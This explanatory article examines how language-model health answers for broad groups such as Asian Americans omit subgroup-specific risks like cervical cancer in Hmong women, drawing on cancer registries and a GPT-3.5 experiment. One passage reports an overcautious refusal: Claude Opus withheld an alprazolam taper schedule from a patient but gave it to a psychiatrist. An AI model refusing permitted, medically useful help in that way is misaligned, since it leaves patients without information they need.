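# How language models' health answers for broad population groups leave out subgroup-specific diseases

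## What general and subgroup-specific health answers are

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People ask these chatbots health questions, and a question about someone's risks may name the population that person belongs to. That label can be a broad category that covers many distinct groups, such as "Asian American," or a subgroup within it, such as Hmong or Korean Americans. The choice of label can change which diseases the answer mentions.

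A general answer to "What health problems should I worry about as an Asian American?" might list type 2 diabetes, heart disease, high blood pressure and stroke, and advise exercise and a yearly doctor's visit. A subgroup-specific answer to "What health problems should I worry about as a Hmong American woman?" might include much of the same list but add cervical cancer, which cancer registries record unusually often among Hmong women, and a reminder to keep up with screening for it. Both answers are invented examples, not model output.

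The list for Asian Americans is a general answer because it gives conditions common to most people in a broad category, or to most people overall. The list that includes cervical cancer is a subgroup-specific answer because it names a condition that is unusually frequent in one subgroup. The two overlap a good deal because Hmong women also get diabetes and high blood pressure. A sensible subgroup-specific answer keeps those conditions and may differ from the general answer by only one added condition.

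In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 25% said they use them to work out what is causing symptoms (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). An earlier KFF poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found nearly the same share, 32%, over the past year. Neither survey separates out questions that name an ethnic group, so how often the situation in the example arises is unknown.

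### Prompts, sampling and temperature

A prompt is the text a person types into a language model. The model computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same prompt can produce a different list of diseases each time.

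Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words. Suppose that, while listing cancers, the model gives "breast" a probability of 0.6, "lung" 0.3 and "cervical" 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the software draws with those odds. At 0.5, it squares each number and rescales, which makes them about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0, it always takes "breast". *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a test of 38 models on real patient cases, used 0 because runs at that setting are easy to repeat. But a single answer at 0 shows only what the model is most likely to write. A disease missing from it might appear in the third or tenth answer at a higher temperature, so showing that a model leaves something out requires asking more than once.

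### How an average hides a subgroup

Part of the problem with broad categories is unrelated to AI and can be shown with arithmetic. In a hypothetical category of one million people, one subgroup makes up a tenth of the population and gets a certain cancer at a rate of 36 cases per 100,000 people a year. The rate among everyone else is 6 per 100,000.

| | People | Rate per 100,000 | Cases a year |
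|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900,000 | 6 | 54 |
| High-risk subgroup | 100,000 | 36 | 36 |
| Whole category | 1,000,000 | 9 | 90 |

The category's rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the people: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 36 = 5.4 + 3.6 = 9. Neither group has a rate of 9. The subgroup's rate is four times that, and the subgroup has 40% of the cases despite being a tenth of the people. If the national rate were 10, a table that printed only the category figure would make this cancer look like a slightly smaller problem for the category than for the country.

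The smaller a high-risk subgroup is, the less it affects the rate for the whole category. If the subgroup makes up a hundredth of the category instead of a tenth, and its own rate stays at 36, the category's rate falls to 6.3, which would give a reader no reason to look for a high-risk subgroup.

A correct figure for a broad group can hide a higher risk in one of its subgroups. *Data disaggregation* (Bhakta, 2022) cites California's death rates from COVID-19 in 2020. The state as a whole had 84 deaths per 100,000 people, and Asians and Pacific Islanders combined had 75, which suggests that the group was at lower risk than the state overall. But Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders counted alone had 123. These are crude rates, not adjusted for age.

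In the invented example, the cancer is "unusually frequent" in the subgroup because its rate of 36 per 100,000 is higher than the rate in other groups. It is still far rarer than diabetes, which affects thousands in every 100,000. A list that ranks conditions by how many people have them will therefore leave this cancer out, even if its writer has perfect figures for the subgroup. To include it, the writer has to compare each disease's rate in the subgroup with its rate in other groups.

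### Why health researchers asked for disaggregated data

Disaggregated data are figures reported for each subgroup and not only for the broad category. More than 50 detailed groups fall under the Asian American, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander heading, according to *Data Disaggregation*, a report from the Association of Asian Pacific Community Health Organizations (AAPCHO). The 29 responses to AAPCHO's 2024 survey of community health centers listed as many as 44 distinct categories.

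Researchers objected to combined figures because of their practical effects. Bhakta explains that tables and charts often showed low rates of disease for Asians and Pacific Islanders, so readers concluded that these communities had no particular health problems, and services for them suffered. Policymakers set priorities from large federal surveys, but before 2003 many national surveys and registries did not collect data by subgroup. Combined health records also understate how common diabetes, for example, is among Filipinos, South Asians and Pacific Islanders, and doctors who rely on those records may not think to screen these patients early.

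Splitting the data makes each sample smaller. If a survey drew 10,000 members of the invented category at random, about 1,000 would come from the high-risk subgroup. At a rate of 36 per 100,000, the expected number of new cancers among them in a year would be 0.36, so the survey would most likely find none. Bhakta warns that small samples of this kind can suggest that groups do not differ when larger ones would show that they do. Interviewing people only in English skews the sample further. Pew's chatbot survey found that 56% of Asian adults use chatbots for health, well above the national 34%, but that figure combines the whole category and represents only English speakers. It is unknown whether Hmong and Japanese Americans use chatbots at similar rates.

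A language model learns from text, and where that text contains only category-wide figures, there is little to learn about the subgroup. Missing subgroup data is therefore one plausible reason, among others, that a model leaves out cervical cancer. The model does not average disease rates itself, so the arithmetic above is not enough to explain the omission.

### False, missing or too general

An answer to the Hmong woman's question can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can contain a false statement, such as that Hmong women seldom get cervical cancer. It can omit relevant content, as when everything on its list is correct but cervical cancer is missing. Or it can be true but too general to act on, such as "keep up with the recommended cancer screenings", which technically covers cervical screening but gives her no reason to think of that test before any other.

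The definition of an omission depends heavily on the word "relevant", since every answer leaves out most of medicine. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, use a harm-based standard, under which an answer is incomplete if what it leaves out could lead a patient to an unsafe decision or delay needed care. Whether an over-general statement counts as an omission also depends on the scorer. A strict scorer who wants the disease named will count "recommended cancer screenings" as an omission of cervical cancer, while a lenient one will give credit for it.

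Studies that count omissions separately from false statements tend to find many omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on questions that doctors had sent to specialists about real patients. Specialists rated the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, so the test could detect both harmful recommendations and missing actions that the patient needed. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on successive stages of care for patients with one type of cancer. Omissions were more common than outright errors in the initial work-up and in follow-up, but outright errors were more common when the models had to work out how far the tumour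 had spread. Listing health risks for a group is more like the work-up, because both require thinking of everything that matters, so omissions are the failure to expect there too. This is an inference, since neither study looked at ethnic subgroups.

An omission is also poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gave models the same clinical problem in two framings. In one case, a patient with ten days' supply left asked how to taper off alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus declined to give a schedule in all five graded answers. When a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, all five answers included a schedule. The framings also differed in wording and clinical detail, and Gringras chose scenarios in which a model's safety training would conflict with giving the medically useful answer. That conflict should not arise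 with cervical cancer. Still, the case shows that a model can leave information out of one answer but provide it when the question is slightly different, so a natural way to check a general answer is to ask again and name the subgroup.

Over-generality is harder to isolate because the sentences in question are true. Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*. They had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash answer health questions first with no information about the person asking, then with a short summary of that person's demographics, conditions and medications. Clinicians who could see the person's full health record rated a sample of the answers from −1 to 1. Scores for agreement with medical consensus were about the same without the summary (0.90) and with it (0.94), but scores for giving clear guidance that a person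 could follow rose from 0.61 to 0.85.

One question in that study asked what tachycardia, a fast heart rate, signifies. The answer without the record explained the term and listed the usual causes. The woman in the record had persistent tachycardia, weight loss and chronic fatigue, and the answer that used the record described her heart rate as a possible clue to the other symptoms. The study shows that an answer without the record can be as true as one with it but much less useful. It cannot show how much ethnic background alone would add, because the summary combined demographics with medical history.

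Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined the hundred worst answers from each of several leading models. Neglect of the patient's particular circumstances explained 35–48% of the failures, and applying a guideline too broadly explained another 22–32%. Invented facts and gaps in knowledge each explained 8% or less. Another language model classified the failures, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off, but the gap between the first two causes and the last two is wide.

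### Why a reader cannot notice an omission

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, which a reader can, in principle, check against other sources. DeLucia and colleagues call omissions "invisible to the patient" and give the example of an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug, so the patient has no hint that there is more to look up.

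The Hmong woman with the general list is in the same position. She can check diabetes, heart disease and high blood pressure and find that each is correct, but she would notice that cervical cancer is missing only if she already knew it belonged there. She may also not think to mention that she is Hmong. Sayres and colleagues point out that people may not know to share the most relevant facts about themselves.

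A fuller answer can make an omission more harmful by making it harder to notice. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about research papers, found that subtle omissions could do as much harm as glaring ones because the answer still looked informative enough. The readers in that study were experts. People asking about their own health have less to compare the answer with, so they are less likely to notice that a disease is missing when the answer lists four correct ones with advice for each.

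For the same reason, users' satisfaction is weak evidence that an answer is complete. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 95% of respondents who use chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. A woman who got the general list could also find it helpful, even if it left out diseases specific to her subgroup.

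## What cancer registries show about Asian American subgroups

We need evidence that a disease is more common in a subgroup before we can call a general answer incomplete. For cancer, that evidence comes mostly from registries, which are public databases of new diagnoses across a state or country. Researchers usually adjust registry rates for age, calculating each group's rate as if all groups had the same mix of ages, so that a group does not look less healthy just because it is older. Many registries combine Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders into one broad category.

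Balasuriya Mudiyanselage, Jayprakash and colleagues (2025), in *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about 21 Asian American groups and compared its answers with published findings on cervical, liver, stomach and breast cancer. Two of the figures they cite are wrong or misleading, but the registry papers support the main pattern.

### Cervical cancer

Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues give a cervical cancer rate of 36.6 per 100,000 for Hmong women in California, compared with 11.8 for Asian and Pacific Islander women combined and 8.0 for White women. They cite a 2010 paper on Pap testing, not cancer rates. The numbers probably come from a registry analysis, *Cervical Cancer Among Hmong Women in California, 1988 to 2000* (Yang, Mills and Riordan, 2004). It found that Hmong women developed and died of cervical cancer at about three times the rate of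 Asian and Pacific Islander women combined and four times the rate of White women. The rates above are roughly consistent with that finding, with ratios of 3.1 and 4.6.

Human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus, causes nearly all cervical cancer. The infection takes years to turn into cancer, and screening can find abnormal cells in time for a doctor to remove them. A high rate is therefore often a sign of missed screening. Yang and colleagues describe a custom of going to traditional healers first, which delays diagnosis. They also report that 51% of the Hmong patients had no treatment, compared with about 5% of White patients. The lack of treatment helps explain the deaths but not the number of new cases.

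The combined cervical cancer rate for Asian and Pacific Islander women has since fallen. *Disparities and trends of the incidence and mortality of female-specific cancers* puts it at 6.1 nationally in 2017–2021, the lowest of any racial or ethnic group. *Surveillance for Cancers Associated with Tobacco Use* gives the same national rate for 2010–2014, when the White rate was 7.3. In the older Californian data, Asian and Pacific Islander women had a higher rate than White women. Someone who saw only the newer figure would conclude that Asian American women have less reason than anyone else to worry about cervical cancer.

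Vietnamese American women are the other group researchers often single out. *A General Pathway Model for Improving Health Disparities* repeats an older rate of 43.0 for them, compared with 7.5 for White women. Their rate is higher than the Hmong rate, but the two come from different sources, so comparing them does not establish which group has the higher risk.

Medical bodies already recommend cervical screening for women in general, at intervals that depend on age and the type of test. Telling a Hmong woman her group's rate of cervical cancer would give her a reason not to put off the usual test, though it would not qualify her for a new one. Many women do put it off. *Prevalence of breast, cervical, and colorectal cancer screenings* reports that in a 2021–2022 New York City survey, 53.2% of Chinese women, 38.8% of Korean women and 12.6% of South Asian women were up to date with Pap tests.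 *Cancer Distribution Among Asian, Native Hawaiian, and Pacific Islander Subgroups* (Bock, Henley and colleagues, 2023), an analysis by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), found that 61.1% of cervical cancers in Korean Americans were at a late stage when diagnosed, compared with 48.3% for Asian Americans overall.

### Liver cancer and two misquoted figures

The main source on liver cancer is a 2018 study by Pham and colleagues of 41,929 Californian cases of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common form, from 1988 to 2012. The ASCO Post's *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Liver Cancer Incidence in California* gives these age-adjusted rates per 100,000:

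| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 47.3 | 14.4 |
| Laotian | 45.6 | 12.3 |
| Cambodian | 42.8 | 11.7 |
| All Asians and Pacific Islanders | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| White | 5.7 | 1.5 |

Pham and colleagues concluded that the three Southeast Asian groups had eight to nine times the risk of White people and more than twice that of other Asian groups. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues cite the same study for rates "eight to nine times higher than other Asian groups", but that figure is for the comparison with White people. They probably took the mistake from a review they drew on, Zavala, Bracci and colleagues (2021), *Cancer health disparities in racial/ethnic minorities in the United States*, which also contains it. Zheng, Araque and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in Diagnosis, Management, and Outcomes of Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, compare the groups with White people, as Pham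 and colleagues did.

The mistake matters because it wrongly implies that other Asian Americans have about the same risk as White people. Zheng and colleagues also cite a study in which Southeast Asians had nearly twice the liver cancer rate of Korean Americans, the next highest group. Combined with Pham's figures, that would put the Korean American rate at roughly four times the White rate. It would therefore be a mistake to treat liver cancer as "a Southeast Asian problem" and leave it out of an answer for a Korean American.

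The other misquotation comes from Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues, who write that Laotian women have "cancer rates more than nine times higher than those of ..." and credit this to a 2023 White House strategy document. The claim is most likely about liver cancer alone, where Pham's figures make the rate for Laotian women 8.2 times the White rate. It cannot be right for all cancers combined. *Cancer incidence in the Hmong in California, 1988-2000* (Mills, Yang and Riordan, 2005) gives an overall cancer rate of 478 per 100,000 for White Californians in that period, and nine times that would mean more than 4% of Laotian women getting cancer every year. Differences in overall rates between Asian American and Pacific Islander subgroups are also much smaller. In a release on its 2016 report, the American Cancer Society put the rates among men between 216.8 for Asian Indians and Pakistanis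 and 526.5 for Samoans, a 2.4-fold difference.

The main causes of liver cancer differ by subgroup. Zheng and colleagues report that chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver, is the leading cause among Chinese, Korean and Southeast Asian Americans. Hepatitis C is the leading cause among Japanese Americans. Liver cancer linked to fatty liver disease is most common among Filipinos and Pacific Islanders. Knowing the subgroup therefore helps in deciding what to check for and how worried to be.

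US and European guidelines advise an ultrasound every six months, sometimes with a blood test, for people with chronic hepatitis B or cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). For people with hepatitis B but no cirrhosis, the US guidance sets the starting age partly by ancestry, for example about 40 for Asian men and 50 for Asian women. Ancestry alone is not a reason for scans, so a Vietnamese American who learns of the higher risk should first ask for a hepatitis B blood test. Someone who tests negative and has a healthy liver would not need regular scans.

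Even people who qualify for scans often do not get them. Zheng and colleagues cite two systematic reviews in which only 18% and 24% of eligible patients got them. Doctors may also not know who qualifies. In the American Gastroenterological Association's August 2026 interview *Vietnamese American patients faced highest liver cancer risk, study finds*, a researcher said that only 35% of the liver cancer patients in her study had cirrhosis in their health records, when she would have expected 80–90%.

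*Liver Cancer Etiology in Asian Subgroups and American Indian, Black, Latino*, a newer registry study of 31,671 Californian patients, still places Cambodian and Vietnamese people among the groups with the highest rates of liver cancer, alongside American Indian and Latino people. Cases caused by viruses are declining while those linked to alcohol and metabolic disease are rising, so an answer that mentions only hepatitis B will become less complete over time.

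### Stomach cancer

*Stomach cancer disparity among Korean Americans by tumor characteristics* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used data from the same Californian registry for 1988–2012. Korean Americans had about five times the stomach cancer rate of White people and twice that of Japanese Americans, so the Japanese American rate was about two and a half times the White rate.

Japanese Americans had the second-highest stomach cancer rate in an earlier comparison, but they ranked lower in results that Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced in 2020. Those results covered cancers in the main part of the stomach among people aged 50 and over. The rate was 49 per 100,000 for Korean Americans, 23.9 for Vietnamese Americans, 21.1 for Cambodian, Laotian, Hmong and Thai Americans together, and 19.2 for Japanese Americans. Rates for all ages would be lower, because stomach cancer mostly affects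 older people. There is a very strong case for mentioning stomach cancer to Korean Americans, and an answer that mentions it to Japanese Americans should probably mention it to Vietnamese Americans too.

The strongest known risk factor for stomach cancer is *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach lining. Lee and colleagues cite a study of stomach tissue samples that found it in 19% of Korean Americans and 10% of White people. But Chinese Americans had an infection rate similar to that of Korean Americans, and their stomach cancer rate was only about 30% as high, so infection cannot fully explain the differences between groups. More harmful East Asian strains, salted food and smoking may account for some of the rest.

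Birthplace probably matters as well. About 98% of the Korean American patients were born in Korea, while about half of the Japanese American patients were born in the United States. The rate among Korean Americans was only 40–50% of the rate in South Korea, and the rate among Japanese Americans was an even smaller fraction of the rate in Japan. This suggests that risk falls as families spend longer in the United States, but Lee and colleagues had too few cases to calculate separate rates by birthplace, and US-born Korean Americans also tend to be younger. The fivefold figure may therefore not apply to a 25-year-old Korean American born in the United States.

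South Korea has a national programme that offers stomach cancer screening to adults from the age of 40. In South Korea, 57% of stomach cancers were still confined to the stomach at diagnosis, compared with 43% among Korean Americans and about 30% in other Californian groups. The United States has no equivalent programme, and the Vanderbilt study team was gathering evidence for screening guidelines. Doctors can still test for *H. pylori* and treat it with antibiotics. A useful answer for a Korean American would mention that test and suggest asking whether an endoscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera) makes sense, particularly if they were born in Korea.

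### HER2-positive breast cancer

HER2 is a protein that makes some breast cancers grow faster. Citing a 2011 Californian registry study by Telli and colleagues, Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues report that Korean, Filipina, Vietnamese and Chinese women are more likely than White women to be diagnosed with HER2-positive cancer. They add that the rate has been rising by as much as 4% a year among Korean women born abroad and Filipina women born in the United States.

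Telli and colleagues give no rates per 100,000, which makes this the weakest of the four examples. They studied subtypes of breast cancer, so a raised risk may mean that a larger share of these women's breast cancers are HER2-positive, not that more of the women get breast cancer. A health answer that confused the two could frighten people for no reason.

The finding is also harder for a healthy person to use. A mammogram looks for breast cancer of any subtype, and laboratories test for HER2 only after a doctor has taken a sample of the tumour. The result then matters a great deal for treatment, because some drugs target HER2. But for a woman who asks what to worry about, "keep up with mammograms" covers nearly everything she can do, so omitting the subtype matters much less than omitting cervical cancer for a Hmong woman.

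### National figures on cases and deaths

The CDC analysis by Bock and colleagues covers 25 Asian and Pacific Islander subgroups and about 99% of the US population for 2015–2019. It reports each cancer's share of a subgroup's new cancer cases rather than rates, because the country lacks current population counts for every subgroup. *Disparities in Cancer Mortality among Disaggregated Asian American Subpopulations, 2018–2021* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) uses death certificates to calculate each cancer's share of all deaths. Both papers compare subgroups with Asian Americans as a whole, and neither paper's table includes White people.

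| | Liver, % of new cancers | Stomach, % of new cancers | Liver, % of all deaths | Stomach, % of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laotian | 11.7 | 3.0 | – | – |
| Cambodian | 11.0 | 2.2 | – | – |
| Vietnamese | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.86 | 1.12 |
| Hmong | 7.9 | 6.2 | – | – |
| Korean | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.55 | 2.24 |
| Japanese | 3.1 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 0.89 |
| Filipino | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.55 | 0.53 |
| All Asian Americans | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.02 | 1.04 |

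Liver cancer is high among Laotian, Cambodian and Vietnamese Americans, and stomach cancer is high among Korean Americans, as the Californian rates would suggest. Japanese Americans are close to the average for stomach cancer cases and slightly below it for deaths, another sign that the older claim about them has weakened. Hmong Americans also have a high share of stomach cancer, which is easy to overlook because discussions of Hmong health tend to focus on cervical cancer.

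"Southeast Asian" is itself a broad category that hides differences between subgroups. Liver cancer makes up 5.8% of new cancers among Southeast Asians as a whole, but 11.7% among Laotian Americans and 3.1% among Filipino Americans. *Hepatocellular Carcinoma in Southeast Asian Americans*, a 2026 review, pools these populations but warns that their risks differ substantially.

However, a cancer can make up a large share of a group's cases simply because other cancers are rare in that group. Mills and colleagues found that Hmong Californians had an overall cancer rate of 284 per 100,000, compared with 362.6 for Asians and Pacific Islanders combined. With those totals, liver cancer would make up about 1.3 times as large a share of Hmong cases even if both groups had the same liver cancer rate. The share in the CDC data is 1.9 times as large, so liver cancer is probably more common among Hmong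 people, but by less than the table suggests. This check is rough because the two sources cover different years and places.

Zhu and colleagues had to put Hmong, Cambodian and Laotian people into "other Asians", and they counted cervical and uterine cancers together. Their death data therefore can't show how many Hmong women died of cervical cancer.

Broad categories can also hide errors in the formulas doctors use to estimate how likely a patient is to have a bad outcome. Movva and colleagues (2023) studied these formulas in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*. A formula can look accurate for Asian patients overall but underestimate the risk for one subgroup, and a hospital that records only "Asian" would have no way to detect the error.

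### How far to trust the rates

The exact rates are uncertain because the case counts are small. Mills and colleagues had only 749 Hmong cancer cases of all types over 13 years. Suppose 50 were cervical cancers, a number invented for illustration. Chance could plausibly produce about 37 to 66 cases, so a measured rate of 36.6 would be compatible with a true rate between roughly 27 and 48. Even the low end is more than three times the White rate of 8.0. Yang and colleagues also had to estimate the number of Hmong women between censuses, which adds further error. An answer could reasonably call cervical cancer "several times as common", but "4.6 times" is too precise.

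The age of the data is a more serious problem for the Hmong figures, which end in 2000. Since then, women who grew up with vaccines and regular screening have become a larger part of the population. *Cancer patterns in Hmong in Minnesota, 2000 to 2012* (Oyenuga, Yang and colleagues, 2018) is more recent and covers another state, but it relies on proportional incidence ratios. These compare shares of cases, so they have the same weakness as the CDC data. An answer to a Hmong woman can reasonably be expected to mention cervical cancer, but it should not present a rate from the 1990s as her risk today.

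Ratios can also make a rare disease sound common. Laotian women had 8.2 times the White rate of liver cancer, and Hmong women had 4.6 times the White rate of cervical cancer. Although the cervical cancer ratio was smaller, it meant about 29 extra cases per 100,000 women a year, compared with about 11 for liver cancer. Even so, the cervical cancer rate among Hmong women was 36.6 per 100,000, or about one woman in 2,700 each year. The reason to mention such a disease ahead of more common ones is often that something can be done about it, such as screening for cervical cancer.

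### Federal rules on subgroup data

Better cancer rates for subgroups depend partly on what the government asks people. The Office of Management and Budget sets the minimum race and ethnicity categories for federal agencies, and its 1997 standard required only "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander". A March 2024 revision requires agencies to collect more detail by default, with boxes for Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese, and a space to write in another group, such as Hmong. Agencies have until 2029 to comply, so federal data published in 2026 may still use the old categories.

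Health agencies can collect subgroup data without publishing it. Kong, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Health Disparity Measurement Among Asian American, Native Hawaiian, and Pacific Islander Populations*, searched state health department websites in late 2021. They found that 49 states reported health measures by race or ethnicity, but only two gave figures for any Asian or Pacific Islander subgroup. Standards for federally funded health surveys already included subgroups, but agencies could merge the answers back into broad categories, and the standards did not apply to state reports.

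## An experiment that asked GPT-3.5 about 21 Asian American groups

Registry data can show which diseases an answer about a subgroup should mention, but finding out whether language models mention them requires testing the models. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues, four researchers at Arizona State University, asked GPT-3.5 one question about 21 Asian American subgroups and about "Asian American", the reference group. They measured how much each subgroup's answers differed from the reference answers and looked for missing diseases, such as cervical cancer. Their paper came out in August 2025, and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society published it in October.

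### The prompt and the sampling

The 21 subgroups follow a US Census Bureau breakdown and range from Chinese and Indian Americans, who number in the millions, to very small populations such as Bhutanese and Okinawan Americans. Some labels are still broad. The researchers acknowledge that "Indian", for instance, covers people from many regions and language groups.

Each prompt began with "Generate important health issues that I should be concerned about as a", followed by the group's name and a second sentence, "Be faithful to all the provided demographic features I did not specify."

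The prompt's second sentence contradicts itself, because a feature can't be both provided and unspecified. It could be a request to imagine a typical member of the group, with a typical age, income and migration history, which could push the answers towards stereotypes. It could also be a request to assume nothing beyond the ethnic label, which could push them towards general advice. The researchers did not try the question without this sentence, so its effect is unknown. The wording was the same for all 22 labels, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair, but the sentence may have made the differences larger or smaller than an ordinary question would. The prompt also left out age, sex and birthplace, which all affect a person's risks.

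The researchers collected the answers between August and October 2024 through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets a program send prompts to a model. They used gpt-3.5-turbo at a temperature of 1. For each label, they requested ten answers at a time and repeated the request 100 times, which gave 1,000 answers per label and 22,000 in total.

Collecting this many answers is a strength of the study, because a single answer can leave out a disease by chance. If GPT-3.5 mentioned a condition in only 1% of its answers about a group, the condition would appear about ten times in 1,000 answers, and the probability of it never appearing would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99^1,000).

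The researchers requested small batches because they worried that asking for all 1,000 answers at once would make them repetitive or lower in quality. This precaution was probably unnecessary. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes the setting as the number of answers to generate for each prompt, so the ten answers in a batch should be separate draws, not ten parts of one long text. Newer OpenAI models don't accept the setting, so anyone repeating the experiment on one of them would have to send the prompt 1,000 times, which should be equivalent.

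The study's results are evidence only about how GPT-3.5 answered one wording of the question, and OpenAI has released many newer models since.

### Comparing the order of the conditions

The researchers counted how often each health condition appeared in a group's 1,000 answers and ranked the conditions by frequency. They then compared each subgroup's ranking with the Asian American ranking using Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree.

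| Rank | Asian American answers | Subgroup answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diabetes | Diabetes |
| 2 | Heart disease | Hepatitis B |
| 3 | Hepatitis B | Heart disease |
| 4 | Osteoporosis | Osteoporosis |

Four conditions make six possible pairs. Both rankings put five of the pairs in the same order; for example, diabetes comes before osteoporosis in each. They disagree only about heart disease and hepatitis B. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs:

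τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings.

The researchers also report a "rank distance", which they define as the number of disagreeing pairs. Their values run from 0.11 to 0.39, so they must have divided that number by the total number of pairs. In the example, the distance is 1/6, or about 0.17.

This distance adds no information beyond tau. If there are no ties, every pair either agrees or disagrees, so tau equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that disagree. The distance is that share, so it equals (1 − τ)/2, which in the example is (1 − 0.67)/2 = 0.17. All 21 published distances match this formula to within about 0.01. The researchers note when a subgroup has both a low tau and a high rank distance, but these are the same finding.

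Chinese and Taiwanese American answers had the highest tau, 0.77, with about 11% of pairs in a different order from the reference. Indian American answers had the lowest, 0.22, with 39% of pairs in a different order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 50% of pairs, so the Indian American order was only somewhat closer to the reference than chance. Sri Lankan (0.30) and Bhutanese (0.32) answers were the next lowest. Agreement with the reference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold for the Indian, Sri Lankan and Bhutanese groups.

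Small differences in tau mean little. Tau was 0.44 for the Filipino answers and 0.49 for the Pakistani answers. Each comparison involved about 20 conditions, or about 190 pairs, so the gap amounts to roughly five pairs. Conditions that GPT-3.5 mentioned almost equally often could easily swap ranks in a new set of answers.

A more serious problem for a study of omissions is that tau can only compare conditions that have a place in both rankings. The researchers do not explain what they did with the other conditions, but their p-values suggest that they left them out. A p-value here is the probability that two unrelated rankings would give a tau at least as far from zero as the one observed, and it depends on how many conditions the rankings contain. Hmong answers had a tau of 0.38 and a p-value of 0.041, which fit a ranking of 16 conditions, the number that the Hmong and Asian American lists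 have in common. With all 25 conditions on the Asian American list, the p-value would have been about 0.008. The p-values for other subgroups fit the same explanation.

The researchers therefore almost certainly left out every condition that was not on both lists. The Hmong list had 40 conditions, so 24 of them did not affect tau. Tau would have been the same even if GPT-3.5 had named cervical cancer in every Hmong answer and no Asian American answer.

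### Comparing topics

The remaining measures compare the topics of the answers. The researchers split the answers into sentences and used a program called BERTopic to group them by topic. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups sentences with similar numbers. The researchers ran it separately for each label, trying 135 combinations of settings each time to look for topics whose main words often occurred together and overlapped little with those of other topics.

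The researchers then pooled the topics from all the labels and sorted them into clusters. One cluster covered eye examinations, another diabetes and blood pressure, and another depression and stigma. Each label's profile is the share of its topics in each cluster.

These profiles count topics rather than sentences, so a topic that covers thousands of sentences has the same weight as one that covers a few dozen. The program may also have divided one subgroup's answers more finely than another's, since the best settings could differ between labels. Part of the distance between two profiles may therefore come from the sorting rather than from what GPT-3.5 wrote.

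#### Jensen–Shannon divergence

To compare two profiles, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far each profile is from the average of the two. If the profiles are p and q, and their average is m = ½(p + q), the formula is:

JS(p, q) = ½ [KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(p‖m) is the sum, over all clusters, of the cluster's share in p times the logarithm of the ratio of its share in p to its share in m.

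Suppose there were only two clusters, physical disease and mental health. The reference profile has 80% of its topics in the first and 20% in the second, and a subgroup's profile has 40% and 60%, so the average profile is 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, the KL divergences of the two profiles from this average are about 0.092 and 0.081, and half their sum is 0.086. Identical profiles would give 0. Using the average avoids a division by zero when one group has no topics in some cluster.

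The largest possible value is 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with logarithms to base 2. The researchers do not say which logarithm they used, so comparing their values with each other is safer than comparing them with a maximum.

They also calculated the cosine distance, which treats each group's list of numbers as an arrow. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction.

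#### Distance after correspondence analysis

Correspondence analysis turns a table of categories into a map. The table had a row for each cluster and a column for each label, and the method placed labels with similar profiles close together. The researchers then measured the straight-line distance from each subgroup to "Asian American".

With every dimension of the map kept, that distance is the chi-square distance. If a and b are two groups' shares in a cluster, and c is the cluster's share across all groups, then:

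distance² = sum over all clusters of (a − b)² / c

Dividing by c makes a given difference count for more in a rare cluster. If two groups differ by ten percentage points in a cluster that holds 40% of all topics, this adds 0.01/0.40 = 0.025 to the squared distance. The same difference in a cluster that holds 2% adds 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, twenty times as much.

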